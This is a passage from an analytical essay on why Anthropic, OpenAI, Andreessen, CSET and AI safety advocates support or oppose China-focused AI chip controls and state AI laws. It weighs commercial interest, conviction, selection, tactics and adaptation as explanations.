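American AI developers have a commercial interest in restricting their Chinese rivals. Chip controls limit Chinese developers' computing power, rules against distillation stop them from copying American models, and describing AI development as a race makes an American developer look like a national asset. If this interest explained the support for controls, every American company that builds frontier models should support them, because they all compete with Chinese developers.

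Anthropic supported the 2026 bills, while groups representing OpenAI and Google lobbied against them. OpenAI and Google would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but other interests, such as selling services abroad and staying on good terms with Nvidia, may matter more to them. Anthropic also depends on suppliers and wants foreign customers, however, so something other than the gain from weaker rivals must explain the difference. The most likely explanation is its leaders' beliefs about AI and China.

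Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned firms. This is evidence of sincerity, although a company can sincerely hold a belief that serves its interests. The lost revenue may be small compared with the benefit of slowing its competitors, and a reputation for putting national security first could win government customers. Mowshowitz has noted that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 by arguing for narrow, careful intervention, though he thought the bill was already narrow. In that case, the company's caution about regulation also served its interests.

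Michael Dickens suggested that belief and interest could become mixed before a company has any revenue, because people who start an AGI company must already think that building AGI is right. For someone who also thinks AGI might kill everyone, one of the few arguments that could justify building it is that somebody worse will do so otherwise. People who found that argument unconvincing would not have started the company. By this reasoning, Anthropic's leaders could be entirely honest about China and still be very unrepresentative of the people who share their fear of AI.

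OpenAI's use of the China argument looks more like convenience. In 2025, the company told the White House that state AI laws helped China. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since both backed SB 315, an Illinois bill. By then, state laws on frontier safety had begun to resemble one another, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had started to praise "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws, thereby setting the national rules. China was no less of a competitor, but state laws had become less costly to comply with, which suggests that cost had been OpenAI's real objection.

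Andreessen's position is the simplest to explain. According to Transformer, he wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His firm invests in companies that such regulation would burden, so his argument serves his financial interest, though he may also believe it. He is not an AI safety advocate, so his agreement with the hawks is not surprising.

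### Which explanations survive, and for whom

Persuasion best explains the views of writers such as Mowshowitz and Alexander, who have no job in Washington and do not need hawks' approval. Both support limits on China's chips but reject other parts of the race story, which would be unlikely if they had simply joined a side. Readers can also judge some of the reasoning on its merits, without any social explanation. The argument in *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, for example, depends on a claim about moral progress under free discussion.

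Conviction and selection together are a more likely explanation for Amodei's position than adaptation to Washington. He seems to have been hawkish from Anthropic's early years, and he has since moved away from hawks on regulation and the pace of AI development. Anthropic's interests probably strengthened his conviction and may have kept him from questioning it, but they do not explain why the company acts differently from its American competitors.

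Selection also fits CSET's founding generation. Open Philanthropy chose a director who already knew the intelligence world, and he built a centre for people who wanted to advise it. They may have adapted to that world afterwards, but CSET's public work in those years was more cautious about racing than the adaptation theory would predict.

Tactics best explain the behavior of the advocacy groups that gathered signatures and votes from China hawks in 2026 but say openly that they also want domestic safety laws. An outsider can't be certain that the groups' younger staff separate the hawkish argument from the groups' own aims, since some of them have heard only that argument.

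Adaptation is most plausible among junior and middle-ranking policy staff in think tanks, fellowships and government offices. Every day they face the pressures that Habryka described, and few of them have an independent public voice. But the evidence is weakest for this group, and selection would explain all of it equally well. The evidence consists mainly of Habryka's impression, a rumour he thought as likely false as true, and a remark that many people worried about existential risk had expressed very hawkish opinions at a security forum in Las Vegas.

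The defence bill may be a better test of why advocates sided with the hawks than anyone's memory. If Congress passes its chip measures, advocates who joined the hawks for tactical reasons would probably turn to binding rules for American developers, as Steinhauser says he will, and be willing to lose hawkish friends over them. Those who have adapted to the hawks' views would probably find another reason to tighten the controls. Staff who stay silent in public will still be hard to classify, but their organisations will have to choose which bills to support next.
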